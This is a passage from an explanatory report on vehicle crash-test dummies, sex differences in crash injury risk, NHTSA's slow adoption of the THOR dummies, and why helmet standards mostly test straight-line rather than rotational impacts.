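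The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that runs its own crash ratings, suspected the cars explained much of the gap in injury risk between women and men. According to its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), more than 20 percent of the men in its data crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5 percent of the women. Men also tended to be in heavier vehicles within each class, and they more often drove the car that hit the other, which is the safer one to be in.

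Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, therefore compared women and men only in frontal crashes in which an airbag deployed and which involved either a single vehicle or vehicles of similar size or weight, so that a mismatch between vehicles would have made little difference. Before this restriction, women were about three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. Afterwards, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were still 2.23 times men's, but for serious injuries outside the arms and legs the ratio was 0.98. The confidence interval for the serious-injury ratio runs from 0.56 to 1.7, so it does not rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

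Vehicle choice is a weaker explanation for the gap in deaths that Kahane found. He compared drivers and passengers in the same car, so women's preference for lighter cars could hardly have caused it. The two results are compatible, because most of Kahane's cars were older and many occupants wore no seat belt.

Craig and colleagues at NHTSA ran the broadest analysis, using crashes from 2000 to 2022. They built 150 models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types, and drew on 23 factors besides sex, including height, body mass index, belt use, change of speed, intrusion into the cabin and the relative weight of the vehicles. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models and men in none. With a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would give about seven or eight significant results, split between the sexes. This is only a rough check because the models overlap,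 but chance clearly does not explain a difference this large.

The odds ratios shrink as the injuries get worse, except in rollovers, where the pattern is less clear:

| Injury | All non-rollover crashes | Frontal crashes | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | **1.39** | **1.46** | **1.55** |
| Serious or worse | 1.15 | 1.16 | **1.61** |
| Severe or worse | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.05 |

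Bold figures are statistically significant. About 68 percent of the people in the data lacked at least one relevant variable, which Craig and colleagues filled in from similar cases, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. In its press release on the study, NHTSA called the odds "risk" and led with the finding that women are more likely to be hurt, while IIHS stressed how much of the difference disappears in similar crashes. Both were partly right, because women suffer more moderate injuries even in comparable crashes, but the evidence for a gap in the worst injuries is much weaker.

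### How much of the gap comes from the dummy?

None of these studies measures the dummy's effect. Each controls for some other causes, but the difference that remains may include the effects of anatomy, how close people sit to the wheel, and cars that suit male bodies better. To isolate the dummy's effect, researchers would need to compare cars developed with an average-sized female dummy against similar cars developed without one, and no regulator has ever required carmakers to use such a dummy.

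In new cars, the studies find little remaining gap between men's and women's risk of death for the choice of dummy to explain. In rollovers, women have 61 percent higher odds of serious injury than men. The choice of dummy in NHTSA's rollover test can't be responsible, because the rating measures how easily a vehicle tips over, but restraints that carmakers tuned in other tests might contribute to the difference.

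Moderate leg and foot injuries are a better candidate. NHTSA found that women's odds of a foot or ankle injury in frontal crashes were 128 percent higher than men's. But a female dummy without sensors in its lower legs would fail to detect these injuries, just as the male dummy does. Adding sensors to the existing dummy's legs might help women sooner than a new dummy would.

Tests with a male dummy have also protected women, because a stronger cabin protects occupants of either sex. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that, in comparable frontal crashes, cars rated good in the IIHS frontal test reduced most injuries at least as much for women as for men, even though the test used an average-sized male dummy. In *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, IIHS argues that putting a female dummy in the driver's seat would not automatically make cars safer for women.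 IIHS has an interest in defending its own tests, but its data support this argument.

### Two car seats

The best evidence against using the average man as the crash-test occupant comes from whiplash, a soft-tissue neck injury that often follows a low-speed collision from behind. Women's risk is about double men's, with estimates since the 1960s ranging from 1.5 to 3 times. Some carmakers tried to reduce whiplash with reactive head restraints, which move towards the head when the occupant's back presses into the seat. Linder and Svensson report that one group of these designs cut permanent impairment by 70 percent among men but raised it by 13 percent among women. A difference in average vulnerability can't easily explain that result, because the same designs helped men and apparently harmed women.

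Rear-impact laboratories mainly use BioRID II, a dummy with a flexible spine that represents an average man. To see what it might be missing, Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, ran six sled tests with Saab 9-3 seats from 1998 to 2002. Insurance data had already shown that the seats' active head restraint helped men more than women. The researchers used BioRID II and an average-sized female prototype, with a change of speed of 16 km/h. They scored both with the standard Neck Injury Criterion, which looks for the head lagging behind the body:

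$$NIC = 0.2\,a_{rel} + v_{rel}^2$$

where $a_{rel}$ and $v_{rel}$ are the acceleration and speed of the top of the spine relative to the head. The recommended limit is 15 m²/s², and both dummies stayed well below it. But a related measure, for the head being pushed forward relative to the body, was almost twice as high for the female dummy. The restraint may have been shoving her head forward.

If that is right, replacing the male dummy would not have been enough, because a regulator who put the female dummy in the Saab seat and kept the usual criterion would still have passed the seat. The test also needed a different measurement and a pass mark suited to women, whose tolerance may be lower.

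In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) extended the comparison to a second car. They tested average-sized female and male dummies at 16 km/h in seats from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4 that had protected men's and women's necks differently in real crashes. The female and male dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers conclude that results from one sex do not adequately predict how the other will respond. They describe the study as the first published to link tests of average-sized dummies of both sexes to real injury outcomes.

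Results from two seats can refute the claim that an average man can always stand in for an average woman, but they can't show how often that substitution gives misleading results, particularly since the researchers chose seats with a known difference. They also don't establish that the female dummy predicts injuries well, because a measure with no validity would still put two seats in the right order half the time. Its chance of ranking five seats correctly would be only 1 in 120. A convincing validation would need many more seats, including some that protect both sexes equally, and ideally the researchers would make their predictions before seeing the injury records.

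Carlsson, Davidsson and Svensson built the female prototype used in the Saab tests from parts of the male BioRID and the small female Hybrid III. They cut into the rubber torso to make it more flexible and used duct tape to smooth the join at the thighs. They then compared its movement in a single sled test with earlier results from six women volunteers. They consider it good enough for studying differences between the sexes, but acknowledge that its biofidelity could be better.

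A more finished alternative appeared in 2023, when the Swedish research institute VTI presented SET 50F and SET 50M, a matching pair of average-sized female and male dummies (VTI, 2023). Astrid Linder had spent 20 years on the female one. Even so, GlobalAutoRegs' *Evaluation for development of regulations for whiplash protection in vehicle seats* (2026), a paper for an international task force on vehicle seats, lists only one size of rear-impact dummy as currently available, the average man.

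## Why has a better crash dummy taken so long to reach US rules?

NHTSA has been researching more advanced dummies since it adopted the Hybrid III in 1986. The main result is THOR (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint), which has two versions, the THOR-50M, representing an average man, and the THOR-05F, representing a small woman. THOR would move more like a person in a crash and measure injuries that the Hybrid III misses. The federal frontal tests already use these two body sizes, so THOR would not add an average woman.

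### What THOR adds

Federal limits on the Hybrid III's readings cover the head, neck, chest and thighs. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023), which proposes adding this dummy to Part 572, also describes injury measures for the abdomen, pelvis and lower legs.

THOR's spine has flexible joints in the chest and lower back, so the torso can bend during a crash. Its rib cage has a more human shape, and sensors track how it deforms in three dimensions at four points, which matters because a shoulder belt crosses the chest diagonally and may press hardest well away from the middle. Sensors at two points track how the abdomen deforms, since a lap belt can injure it by sliding up over the hip bones. In the pelvis, a load cell measures the force that the thigh bone drives into the hip socket. The shin has a section that compresses, a part that imitates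 the Achilles tendon, and load cells at the top and bottom, so THOR can register the kind of leg injuries caused by the footwell that current federal tests don't measure.

THOR may also be better at measuring the difference between good and mediocre restraints. NHTSA cites sled tests in which it was more sensitive than the Hybrid III to differences in crash severity and restraint performance. If two seat belts get the same score in a crash test, the test gives a carmaker no reason to fit the better one.

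To score biofidelity, NHTSA puts the dummy through impacts that researchers have already applied to cadavers, and compares the responses. In simplified form, the score is:

$$B = \frac{|\text{dummy's response} - \text{average cadaver response}|}{\text{standard deviation of the cadaver responses}}$$

As an invented example, suppose cadaver chests compress by 50 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A dummy whose chest compresses by 56 millimetres scores 1, and one whose chest compresses by 32 scores 3, which is much worse. The real calculation compares whole curves over time and averages many tests. One weakness is that a dummy gets a better score when the cadavers vary widely, because its difference from the average is divided by a larger standard deviation. NHTSA found that THOR-50M's responses agreed with the human ones in a wide range of tests, both of single body parts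 and of the whole dummy.

### From the first design to the 2026 roadmap

NHTSA introduced the first version, THOR Alpha, in 2001. It already had the human-like ribs, the sensors at several points in the chest and abdomen, and the instrumented lower legs. Most later work went into making these features practical. A 2005 redesign changed the dummy's dimensions, durability and ease of use. In 2011, engineers modified it again to try to improve its durability and repeatability. They then added a shoulder from a European research project and converted the drawings to metric units. NHTSA published complete sets of drawings in 2015, 2016, 2020 and 2023.

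In December 2015, Federal Register (2015) listed the THOR-50M dummy among the changes NHTSA was considering for its consumer ratings, along with a new frontal crash at an oblique angle. NHTSA formally proposed adding the dummy to Part 572 almost eight years later, on September 7, 2023.

NHTSA said it would separately propose amending FMVSS 208 to let each manufacturer choose between THOR-50M and the Hybrid III, so neither proposal would require THOR. It expected manufacturers to choose THOR because many already develop cars with it and could then use one dummy for both development and compliance. But a manufacturer whose cars do worse with THOR could keep using the Hybrid III.

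A supplementary notice in July 2024 (NHTSA, 2024) added research reports to the public record, but no final rule appears to have followed. *NHTSA Update*, from the crash dummy maker Humanetics, shows how the government's target dates slipped. By spring 2024, the target for the THOR-50M rule was November 2024, the FMVSS 208 option had moved to March 2025, and the THOR-05F proposal had moved to May 2025.

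NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* of December 2024 set out a ten-year roadmap for the consumer ratings. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* listed THOR-50M among the changes for 2024 to 2028, while the agency left THOR-05F to the longer-term list, which ran to 2033. Humanetics' *NCAP Final Rule Roadmap Summary* took this to mean that THOR-50M tests would begin with model year 2027 cars.

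In November 2025 NHTSA released the design of the THOR-05F, a small female dummy with more than 150 sensors, so that dummy makers could build it and carmakers could start testing with it. The release did not add the dummy to any regulation. Humanetics' *The Turning Point for Inclusive Automotive Safety* reports that NHTSA hopes to complete the rule by 2027 or 2028. The company also expects NHTSA to use the dummy in its 2026 vehicle assessments, but this is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, and Humanetics has an obvious interest in early adoption. In its 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, NHTSA promised only to meet or beat the roadmap's deadlines for its female dummies.

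In August 2026 NHTSA proposed moving those deadlines. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), the new roadmap would run from 2026 to 2035 and delay the updated crashworthiness ratings by two years. If that delay covers THOR-50M, and Humanetics was right about the original date, the first cars the US government rates with the dummy will be 2029 models. NHTSA had previously put THOR-05F in its long-term category, which under the new roadmap would run from 2031 to 2035. The public had until October 16, 2026 to comment.

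The position at the start of December 2026 is therefore:

| Use | THOR-50M | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Specification in Part 572 | Proposed in September 2023 | Planned, with a target of 2027 or 2028 |
| Mandatory frontal tests (FMVSS 208) | Planned, as an alternative to the Hybrid III | Under consideration |
| US government ratings | Planned; NHTSA has proposed delaying the updated crash ratings by two years | Planned for the long term |
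| Euro NCAP ratings | In use | Not the dummy that Euro NCAP adopted |

Congress has shown some impatience. A Senate bill originally gave NHTSA 180 days to issue a final rule on THOR-50M, but senators have since removed that wording.

### Nine stages

NHTSA's March 2024 implementation plan divides the life of a new dummy into nine stages (NHTSA, 2024). The agency warns that a complete programme often takes more than ten years and costs more than $20 million, excluding staff costs. The plan gives estimates for most stages, using THOR-05F as its example. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) continues that dummy's history to November 2025.

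| Stage | NHTSA's estimate | What happened with THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the need | Months, or over a year for a new body size | First concept in the early 2000s; restarted in 2013 |
| 2. Write specifications | A few months to five years | Began in 2013 |
| 3. Build prototypes | Up to a year to award a contract, then one to three years | Three prototypes built between 2015 and 2018 |
| 4. Inspect and evaluate | Possibly years | 2018 to 2022, then again in 2024 and 2025 after a redesign |
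| 5. Try it in crash tests | Two years or more | A limited series alongside stage 4 |
| 6. Finish the documents | Alongside stage 5 | Injury research from 2016; documents released in November 2025 |
| 7. Propose a rule | Often a year or more | Missed the May 2025 target |
| 8. Answer comments | At least a year | Still to come |
| 9. Publish the final rule | Included in stage 8 | Still to come |

NHTSA received a single early prototype of THOR-05F, the female dummy, in the mid-2000s and tested it only a little. The programme then stopped until 2013, when the male version had reached stage 5. Waiting saved some work, because engineers could reuse improvements to the male dummy's head, neck, chest and legs. But it also meant that women got their dummy later, and that it was again derived partly from an earlier male one.

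The ribs caused the second delay. When engineers put a prototype in a rear seat with a standard belt and ran a sled test at 35 miles per hour, its ribs bent permanently. A bent rib gives a different reading in the next test, so a dummy that isn't durable can't give repeatable results. NHTSA paid for a new chest, updated the three dummies between 2022 and 2024, and then had to check again whether they responded like a human body, withstood testing and gave results that matched one another.

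By contrast, THOR-50M's designers produced a recognisable THOR in 2001 and kept revising it, so most of the 22 years before the 2023 proposal went into repeating stages 3 to 6. By March 2024 the dummy was in stage 8, where it appears to remain. That wait is not yet unusual, since recent dummies took between two years (for two side-impact models) and eight years (for a child dummy) to get from a proposal to a final rule.

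### Missed milestones and a shrinking agency

The plan exists because GAO criticised NHTSA in March 2023. GAO's *Vehicle Crash Tests* found that the agency had identified the greater risks to women and older people at least two decades earlier but had not completed its response. NHTSA had also missed some of its own milestones for putting advanced dummies into crash tests. Agency officials blamed research problems, among other things. GAO accepted that these had contributed but also faulted NHTSA for having no comprehensive plan.

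NHTSA agreed to write a plan by December 30, 2023, and published it in March 2024. The plan still listed 2023 as the expected completion date for the THOR-05F evaluation, though that year had already ended.

NHTSA has been slow to finish other safety rules too. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), which draws on work by the Congressional Research Service, reports that Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had completed six of them, all late. By December 2024 it had finished 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had required in three transport laws since 2012. If NHTSA misses legal deadlines this often, it's not surprising that a dummy rule with only a target date has taken so long.

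NHTSA's staff has since fallen by 30 percent, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The cuts may well delay the remaining rules, but they can't explain why THOR took until 2023 to reach a proposal.

### Reasons for caution

Some of the delay was justified. The 1972 court ruling requires a dummy to give consistent results before the government can use it against a manufacturer. NHTSA also points out that a modern dummy needs more testing because it has to meet the old requirements with more instruments in more parts of the body.

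The people who would have to use THOR also had reservations. In a survey for the European Commission, the British laboratory TRL asked dummy manufacturers, crash-test laboratories and research laboratories whether THOR-50M was ready for regulation. Its 2021 report recommended possible changes to both the dummy's design and the tests that check whether each dummy performs correctly. These doubts came from specialists who work with dummies, so they can't fairly be attributed to carmakers protecting their old designs.

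Regulators also need new injury risk curves. THOR's chest moves differently from the Hybrid III's, so a reading of 40 millimetres can mean a different chance of a broken rib on each dummy. NHTSA published injury criteria for THOR-50M in 2020. For the small female dummy, researchers have been collecting data from female cadavers since 2016, because NHTSA wants criteria based on women's bodies instead of scaled male data. NHTSA could have had the dummy sooner if it had skipped this work, but with some of the same faults as the old one.

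Mistakes in a federal dummy specification are slow to correct. In 2025, NHTSA was still changing the small female Hybrid III, a 1988 design. The rule, Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025), covers details such as dimensional targets and the box that forms part of the spine. If NHTSA had written the 2005 version of THOR into law, it might have spent the next decade amending it.

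Cost is a weaker excuse. A $20 million programme spread over ten years costs $2 million a year, and frontal crashes killed 15,570 people in American cars and light trucks in 2021. A study for the European Commission estimated that meeting a THOR-based test would initially cost manufacturers about 16 euros per vehicle. It predicted that cars meeting this test would be 6 percent more effective at preventing serious injuries than cars that met the existing one. That forecast assumed stricter injury limits as well as the new dummy, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to THOR.

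### Europe and the question of lock-in

Euro NCAP was already rating cars with THOR-50M when NHTSA proposed adding it to Part 572. This shows the dummy was good enough to compare cars, at least in the form Euro NCAP uses. According to Humanetics' *NHTSA Releases Its US Spring 2023 Regulatory Agenda*, that form has Hybrid III parts in the lower legs, while the American version has THOR's advanced legs. European ratings are therefore good evidence for THOR's chest and abdomen but not for its advanced legs, the part that might help most with women's ankle injuries.

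Euro NCAP could move faster because it runs a rating scheme and publishes its own specification for the dummy. NHTSA documents the dummies for its ratings in Part 572, alongside those for its mandatory tests, so even a new dummy for the ratings has to go through federal rulemaking. Consistency also matters more in a compliance test than in a rating, because inconsistent results could force a manufacturer to recall safe cars.

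Europe's mandatory tests are a fairer comparison, and they make the American delay look less unusual. In 2017, a study for European regulators recommended replacing the average-male Hybrid III with THOR-50M in the United Nations rule for full-width frontal crashes, because the existing test did too little to force better restraints. The European Commission aimed for a vote in late 2021, but in September 2023 NHTSA reported that the UN body was still considering the change.

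A test is locked in only if a workable better one exists, and THOR was not clearly one in 2001, 2005 or 2011. Most of the time THOR-50M spent in development seems to have been needed to finish the engineering. The same seems true of THOR-05F from 2018 to 2025, since a dummy whose ribs bend permanently can't support a legal standard. But the pace of engineering depends partly on money and attention, and NHTSA left the small female version aside for years before 2013, more because of its priorities than because of any scientific obstacle.

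The 2024 roadmap also included a simpler change, which was to put the existing small female Hybrid III in the driver's seat in the frontal rating test, as Australia did in 2018. Unfinished research can't explain the American delay in making this change. The cause was ordinary slowness or low priority, which suggests that the agency would have been late with THOR even if THOR's ribs had held up.

The case that lock-in is delaying THOR-50M has been stronger since about 2023. NHTSA tentatively concluded that the dummy was realistic, repeatable and durable enough for compliance tests, and that it predicted injuries better than the Hybrid III. An agency choosing its first frontal dummy today would almost certainly pick THOR. The Hybrid III remains in use because it is already in the rules, and its use continues by default while there is no final rule. Still, this is a mild form of lock-in, because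 NHTSA is trying to introduce THOR and manufacturers already use it in their own work.

The Hybrid III's history suggests that carmakers could keep using the older dummy for years after a final rule. General Motors petitioned NHTSA to adopt the Hybrid III, so the agency had a finished design and a willing manufacturer, but it still took eleven years after adding the dummy to the rules to make it compulsory. If NHTSA adopts THOR-50M as an option in 2027 and again takes eleven years to require it, carmakers will be able to choose the Hybrid III until 2038.

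## Why do helmet standards mostly test straight-line blows?

Helmet laboratories usually test with a headform, a metal head with an instrument at its centre, rather than the full dummy used in car tests. They strap the helmet to the headform and drop it onto a steel anvil, using a rail or wire to make sure it hits squarely. The instrument measures how abruptly the head stops, but the rig keeps the head from spinning. Riders who crash rarely land squarely on their heads, and researchers have suspected since the 1940s that spinning causes much of the damage to the brain.

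### The guided drop

Every bicycle helmet sold in the United States must be able to pass a guided drop test. CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets* and the notice that created the rule, CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), describe the procedure:

1. The laboratory keeps some sample helmets at room temperature, heats others to about 50°C, chills others to about −15°C, and soaks the rest in water for at least four hours.
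2. A technician straps a helmet to a 5 kg headform and turns it so that the anvil will strike where the reading is likely to be highest.
3. The headform falls about 2 metres onto a flat anvil, hitting it at 6.2 metres per second, or about 1.2 metres onto an anvil shaped like a hemisphere or a kerb, hitting it at 4.8 metres per second.
4. An accelerometer in the headform records the peak acceleration. Four helmets take four blows each, on different parts of the shell, and another four hit the kerb anvil once each.
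5. The model fails if any blow produces more than 300 g, which is 300 times the acceleration due to gravity.

A helmet protects the head by giving it more distance to stop. If the head slows steadily, its deceleration in g is roughly the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. A head that falls 2 metres therefore experiences about 100 g if it stops within 20 millimetres of foam, and about 200 g if it stops within 10 millimetres.

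The 300 g limit was partly a guess. *Helmet Standards*, by the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, an American advocacy group, traces it to cadaver experiments that began at Wayne State University in the 1950s. George Snively of the Snell Foundation, which writes voluntary helmet standards, told the institute in 1982 that 400 g meant almost certain permanent brain injury, and that he and others who wrote the early standards had subtracted 25 percent for safety. He expected a 300 g blow to cause a concussion but not a catastrophic injury. But *Development of the STAR Evaluation System for Assessing Bicycle Helmet Protective Performance* (Bland, McNally and colleagues, 2019) associates 300 g with a more than 50 percent risk of skull fracture or severe brain injury.

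The limit is even looser for young children. CPSC estimated that the head of a child under five weighs 2.8 to 3.9 kg. A force that slows the 5 kg headform at 300 g would slow a 3.9 kg head at about 385 g. In 1995 CPSC proposed a lighter headform and a 250 g limit for this age group, but the final rule kept 5 kg and 300 g for everyone.

The American motorcycle standard, FMVSS 218, allows a peak of 400 g, the level that Snively thought almost certain to cause permanent injury. It also limits the time above 200 g to 2 milliseconds and the time above 150 g to 4 milliseconds (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). Bendig and Wietholter (2026) write in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures*, a report for NHTSA, that the tests have stayed essentially the same since 1973. They tried replacing the official headforms with a set that American bicycle standards already use. That set's dimensions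 come from a 1983 international draft that was never adopted but became the American norm because each new standard cited it.

### The Head Injury Criterion

Peak acceleration takes no account of how long a blow lasts. Car regulators use a score that does, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which also grew out of the Wayne State experiments:

$$HIC = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left\{(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}\right\}$$

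Here $a(t)$ is the head's linear acceleration in g, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end, in seconds, of whichever part of the impact gives the highest score. Suppose the head experiences a constant 100 g for 10 milliseconds:

$$HIC = 0.010 \times 100^{2.5} = 0.010 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

A blow of 200 g for 5 milliseconds changes the head's speed by the same amount but scores about 2,800, because raising acceleration to the power of 2.5 gives extra weight to high values.

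In the first example, the head might stop without turning, or it might rotate violently. The score is 1,000 either way, because the formula doesn't include rotation. The blow would also satisfy both American helmet standards, since 100 g is below all their limits.

### What rotation does to the brain

In 1943 A. H. S. Holbourn, a physicist at Oxford, argued that rotation was the main danger. Brain tissue, like water, is very hard to compress, but its layers slide past one another easily. The brain mostly moves with the skull when the skull moves in a straight line, but when the skull turns suddenly, the outer brain turns first and the inner part lags behind, which stretches the tissue between them. Holbourn demonstrated the effect with gelatine models. In experiments around 1970, monkeys lost consciousness much more readily when their heads rotated than when their heads moved only in a straight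 line.

More recent work supports Holbourn, with some qualifications. Bourdet cites simulations of real accidents in which the head's rotation was the most important factor in brain strain. Bland and colleagues associate linear acceleration with brief pressure differences and local injuries, and rotation with shearing and more widespread damage. Early safety researchers had concentrated on linear acceleration because they saw that people with fractured skulls often had brain injuries too, and inferred that the same measurement would predict both. That inference was reasonable for the worst injuries, but a person can have a concussion without a fracture.

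Rotation matters more if the blow comes at an angle. Studies of cycling crashes commonly put the angle between the head's path and the surface at about 30 to 60 degrees. An oblique impact of this kind has two parts:

$$v_{\text{into surface}} = v\sin\theta \qquad v_{\text{along surface}} = v\cos\theta$$

A head that hits the road at 4.8 metres per second and a 45-degree angle is moving at 3.4 metres per second straight into the road and 3.4 metres per second along it. The motion into the road crushes the helmet's foam, which the guided drop measures. The motion along the road produces friction that can spin the head.

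Laboratories measure the spin as peak rotational velocity, in radians per second, or as peak rotational acceleration. The Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC), which Erik Takhounts and colleagues at NHTSA derived from a computer model of the head, combines the peak velocities about three axes:

$$BrIC = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\omega_x}{66.25}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\omega_y}{56.45}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\omega_z}{42.87}\right)^2}$$

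The three velocities in BrIC describe the head tilting towards a shoulder, nodding and turning from side to side. Nodding at 30 radians per second gives a score of 0.53, and turning at the same speed gives 0.70, because the model's brain tolerates turning less well. BrIC doesn't include linear acceleration, so a laboratory that wants to cover injuries from both straight-line and rotational motion needs to measure HIC as well.

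### The rules in force

The newer motorcycle standards test for rotation, but the main bicycle standards and the American motorcycle standard do not:

| Standard | Helmets it covers | Highest peak acceleration allowed | Oblique test for rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC, 16 CFR 1203 | Bicycle, United States | 300 g | No |
| EN 1078 | Bicycle, Europe | 250 g | Not in the 2012 edition |
| FMVSS 218 | Motorcycle, United States | 400 g, with time limits | No |
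| ECE 22.06 | Motorcycle, countries that apply the UN rule | 275 g | Yes |
| FIM | Motorcycle racing | 275 g | Yes |
| Snell M2025 | Motorcycle, voluntary | 275 g | Yes |

Ultimate Motorcycling's *2021 DOT Certified Helmet Performance Testing Update* gives the 275 g figure for the European, FIM and Snell standards of the time, with some variation between tests. ECE 22.06 took effect on January 3, 2021 and added an oblique test that measures rotational acceleration, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R22*. FIM, the world governing body for motorcycle racing, had already included a rotational test in its first helmet standard, according to the Snell Memorial Foundation's newsletter. Lloyd's *Traumatic Head and Brain Injuries in Helmeted Motorcycle Crashes* (2025) lists Snell M2025 among the standards that now have oblique tests.

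The acceleration limits are not directly comparable, because the drops differ. EN 1078 has a lower limit than CPSC, but when TRL tested to EN 1078, the faster of its two impact speeds was 5.42 metres per second, giving about a quarter less energy than CPSC's 6.2. BHSI's *Helmet Standards Summary* says that EN 1078 permits thinner, less protective helmets than the American standards. EN 1078 also doesn't test for rotation. TRL's *Effects of Headform Type on Cycle Helmet Safety Performance during Oblique Impacts* found that no cycle-helmet certification standard tested for it at the time, although BSI's *Protective helmets. Test methods. Shock absorption including measuring rotational kinematics* now gives laboratories a method.

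American bicycle helmets do not have to pass a rotational test, although some websites say they do. BikeTips' *2026 Helmet Standards Explained*, for example, wrongly calls it a new CPSC requirement. The federal standard, 16 CFR 1203, requires tests of side vision, strap strength, whether the helmet stays on, and impact attenuation (the guided drop), according to a copy that CustomsMobile checked for updates on February 10, 2026. BHSI's *Documents on the CPSC Bicycle Helmet Standard* says the standard has changed only once since 1998, through a letter about parts that stick out of the helmet. None of the titles in CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* from April to August 2026 mentions bicycle helmets.

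### Thirty certified helmets on a sloping anvil

Bland and colleagues, from Virginia Tech and IIHS, examined how much the guided drop fails to measure. They bought 30 popular helmet models for between $10 and $250 each, all certified to the CPSC standard. They dropped each model, on a headform that was free to spin, onto a steel anvil sloping at 45 degrees and covered with sandpaper to imitate a road. They tested impacts at six places on the helmet, at 4.8 and about 7.3 metres per second. Two of those places were on the rim, which cyclists often hit but the standards don't test.

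They then converted each pair of readings into a risk of concussion:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-10.2+0.0433a+0.19686\omega-0.0002075a\omega)}}$$

where $a$ is the peak linear acceleration in g and $\omega$ is the peak rotational velocity in radians per second. The average linear reading at the lower speed was 114 g. If two helmets both gave this reading, but one let the head spin at 18 radians per second and the other at 28, the formula would put the risk of concussion at about 10 percent with the first and 40 percent with the second. A linear test would rate them as equal.

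Real helmets differed even more. At one impact location and speed, the estimated risk varied between models by up to 76 percentage points. The average risk was 25 percent at the lower speed and 93 percent at the higher one. Bland and colleagues weighted the results by how often such impacts occur and added them into a score for each helmet that estimates how many concussions to expect. The best helmet scored 10.9 and the worst 25.3. Helmets with a slip plane, a layer that lets the shell slide relative to the head, scored better than those without.

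The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact risks. The formula comes from head impacts among high-school and college American football players, who differ from cyclists in age, health and the blows they receive. Some evidence suggests the method works for football, where players had fewer concussions in a helmet that did better in the laboratory than in one that did worse. Bland and colleagues had no similar injury data for bicycle helmets.

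### Do helmets make rotation worse?

A helmet that does well in a straight drop could, in principle, make the head spin more. The rotational acceleration is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{F\,r}{I}$$

where $F$ is the friction force along the road, $r$ is the distance from the centre of the head to the point of contact, and $I$ is the resistance of the head and helmet to spinning. A helmet increases $r$, which makes the spin worse, but it also increases $I$, and its foam usually reduces $F$ by softening the impact. Only a test can show which effect wins.

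Lloyd ran 364 tests with motorcycle helmets and 80 with a bare head, at 6 to 18 metres per second, using the head and neck of an average-male Hybrid III crash dummy. Certified helmets reduced the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure based on straight-line acceleration, by an average of 92 percent. But standard motorcycle helmets raised the estimated risk of moderate to critical rotational brain injury by an average of 30 percent compared with no helmet. Lloyd attributes this increase to the helmets' added size and weight. Two advanced designs meant to reduce rotation performed only about 5 percent better than standard certified helmets.

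The 30 percent figure depends heavily on the test dummy. Bland and colleagues left out the neck because the Hybrid III's is too stiff when an oblique blow compresses it, and because other research suggests that a human neck hardly affects the head's first response. Other laboratories use the Hybrid III neck. Including a neck matters because it holds the base of the head while the blow pushes the rest, so even a straight blow can rotate the head. The comparison with a bare head also depends on how the dummy's skin grips the surface. A real scalp has hair and can slide over the skull.

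Injury records give a much better picture of helmets overall. In its 1998 notice, CPSC cites a study of about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area. The researchers compared cyclists with head injuries to cyclists who went to the same emergency rooms with other injuries, which partly answers the objection that helmet wearers ride more carefully. Helmets were associated with a 69 percent lower risk of head injury, a 65 percent lower risk of brain injury and a 74 percent lower risk of severe brain injury. For motorcyclists, a 2008 Cochrane review estimated that helmets reduce the risk of death by 42 percent and of head injury by 69 percent.

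These results don't refute Lloyd, because they count different kinds of brain injury together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 riders without helmets would have suffered 80 local brain injuries and 20 rotational ones. If helmets prevented 90 percent of the local injuries but raised the rotational ones by 30 percent, there would be 8 local injuries and 26 rotational ones. The total would fall by 66 percent, about the same as in Seattle. Injury records therefore make it very unlikely that riders would be safer without a helmet, but they leave open whether helmets increase rotational injuries while preventing many more local ones.

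Straight-line standards have achieved a lot. The helmets in the Seattle study predate the CPSC rule, but the voluntary standards of the time relied on the same kind of drop. Regulators also still use the rule to catch bad products. CPSC's *ProRider Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026) announced the recall of about 9,546 helmets that failed to meet the agency's requirements, including the one for impact. Replacing the guided drop with an oblique test could lose some of this protection, so most reformers want to use both tests.

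Lloyd also thinks the oblique tests in ECE 22.06, Snell M2025 and the second FIM standard "fail to correctly assess" rotational risk. BHSI mentions a study that found current headforms inaccurate in oblique impacts, and critics who think the anvils are rougher than real roads. If these criticisms are right, regulators who copy the new tests now may be stuck with another flawed test for decades.

### The missing threshold

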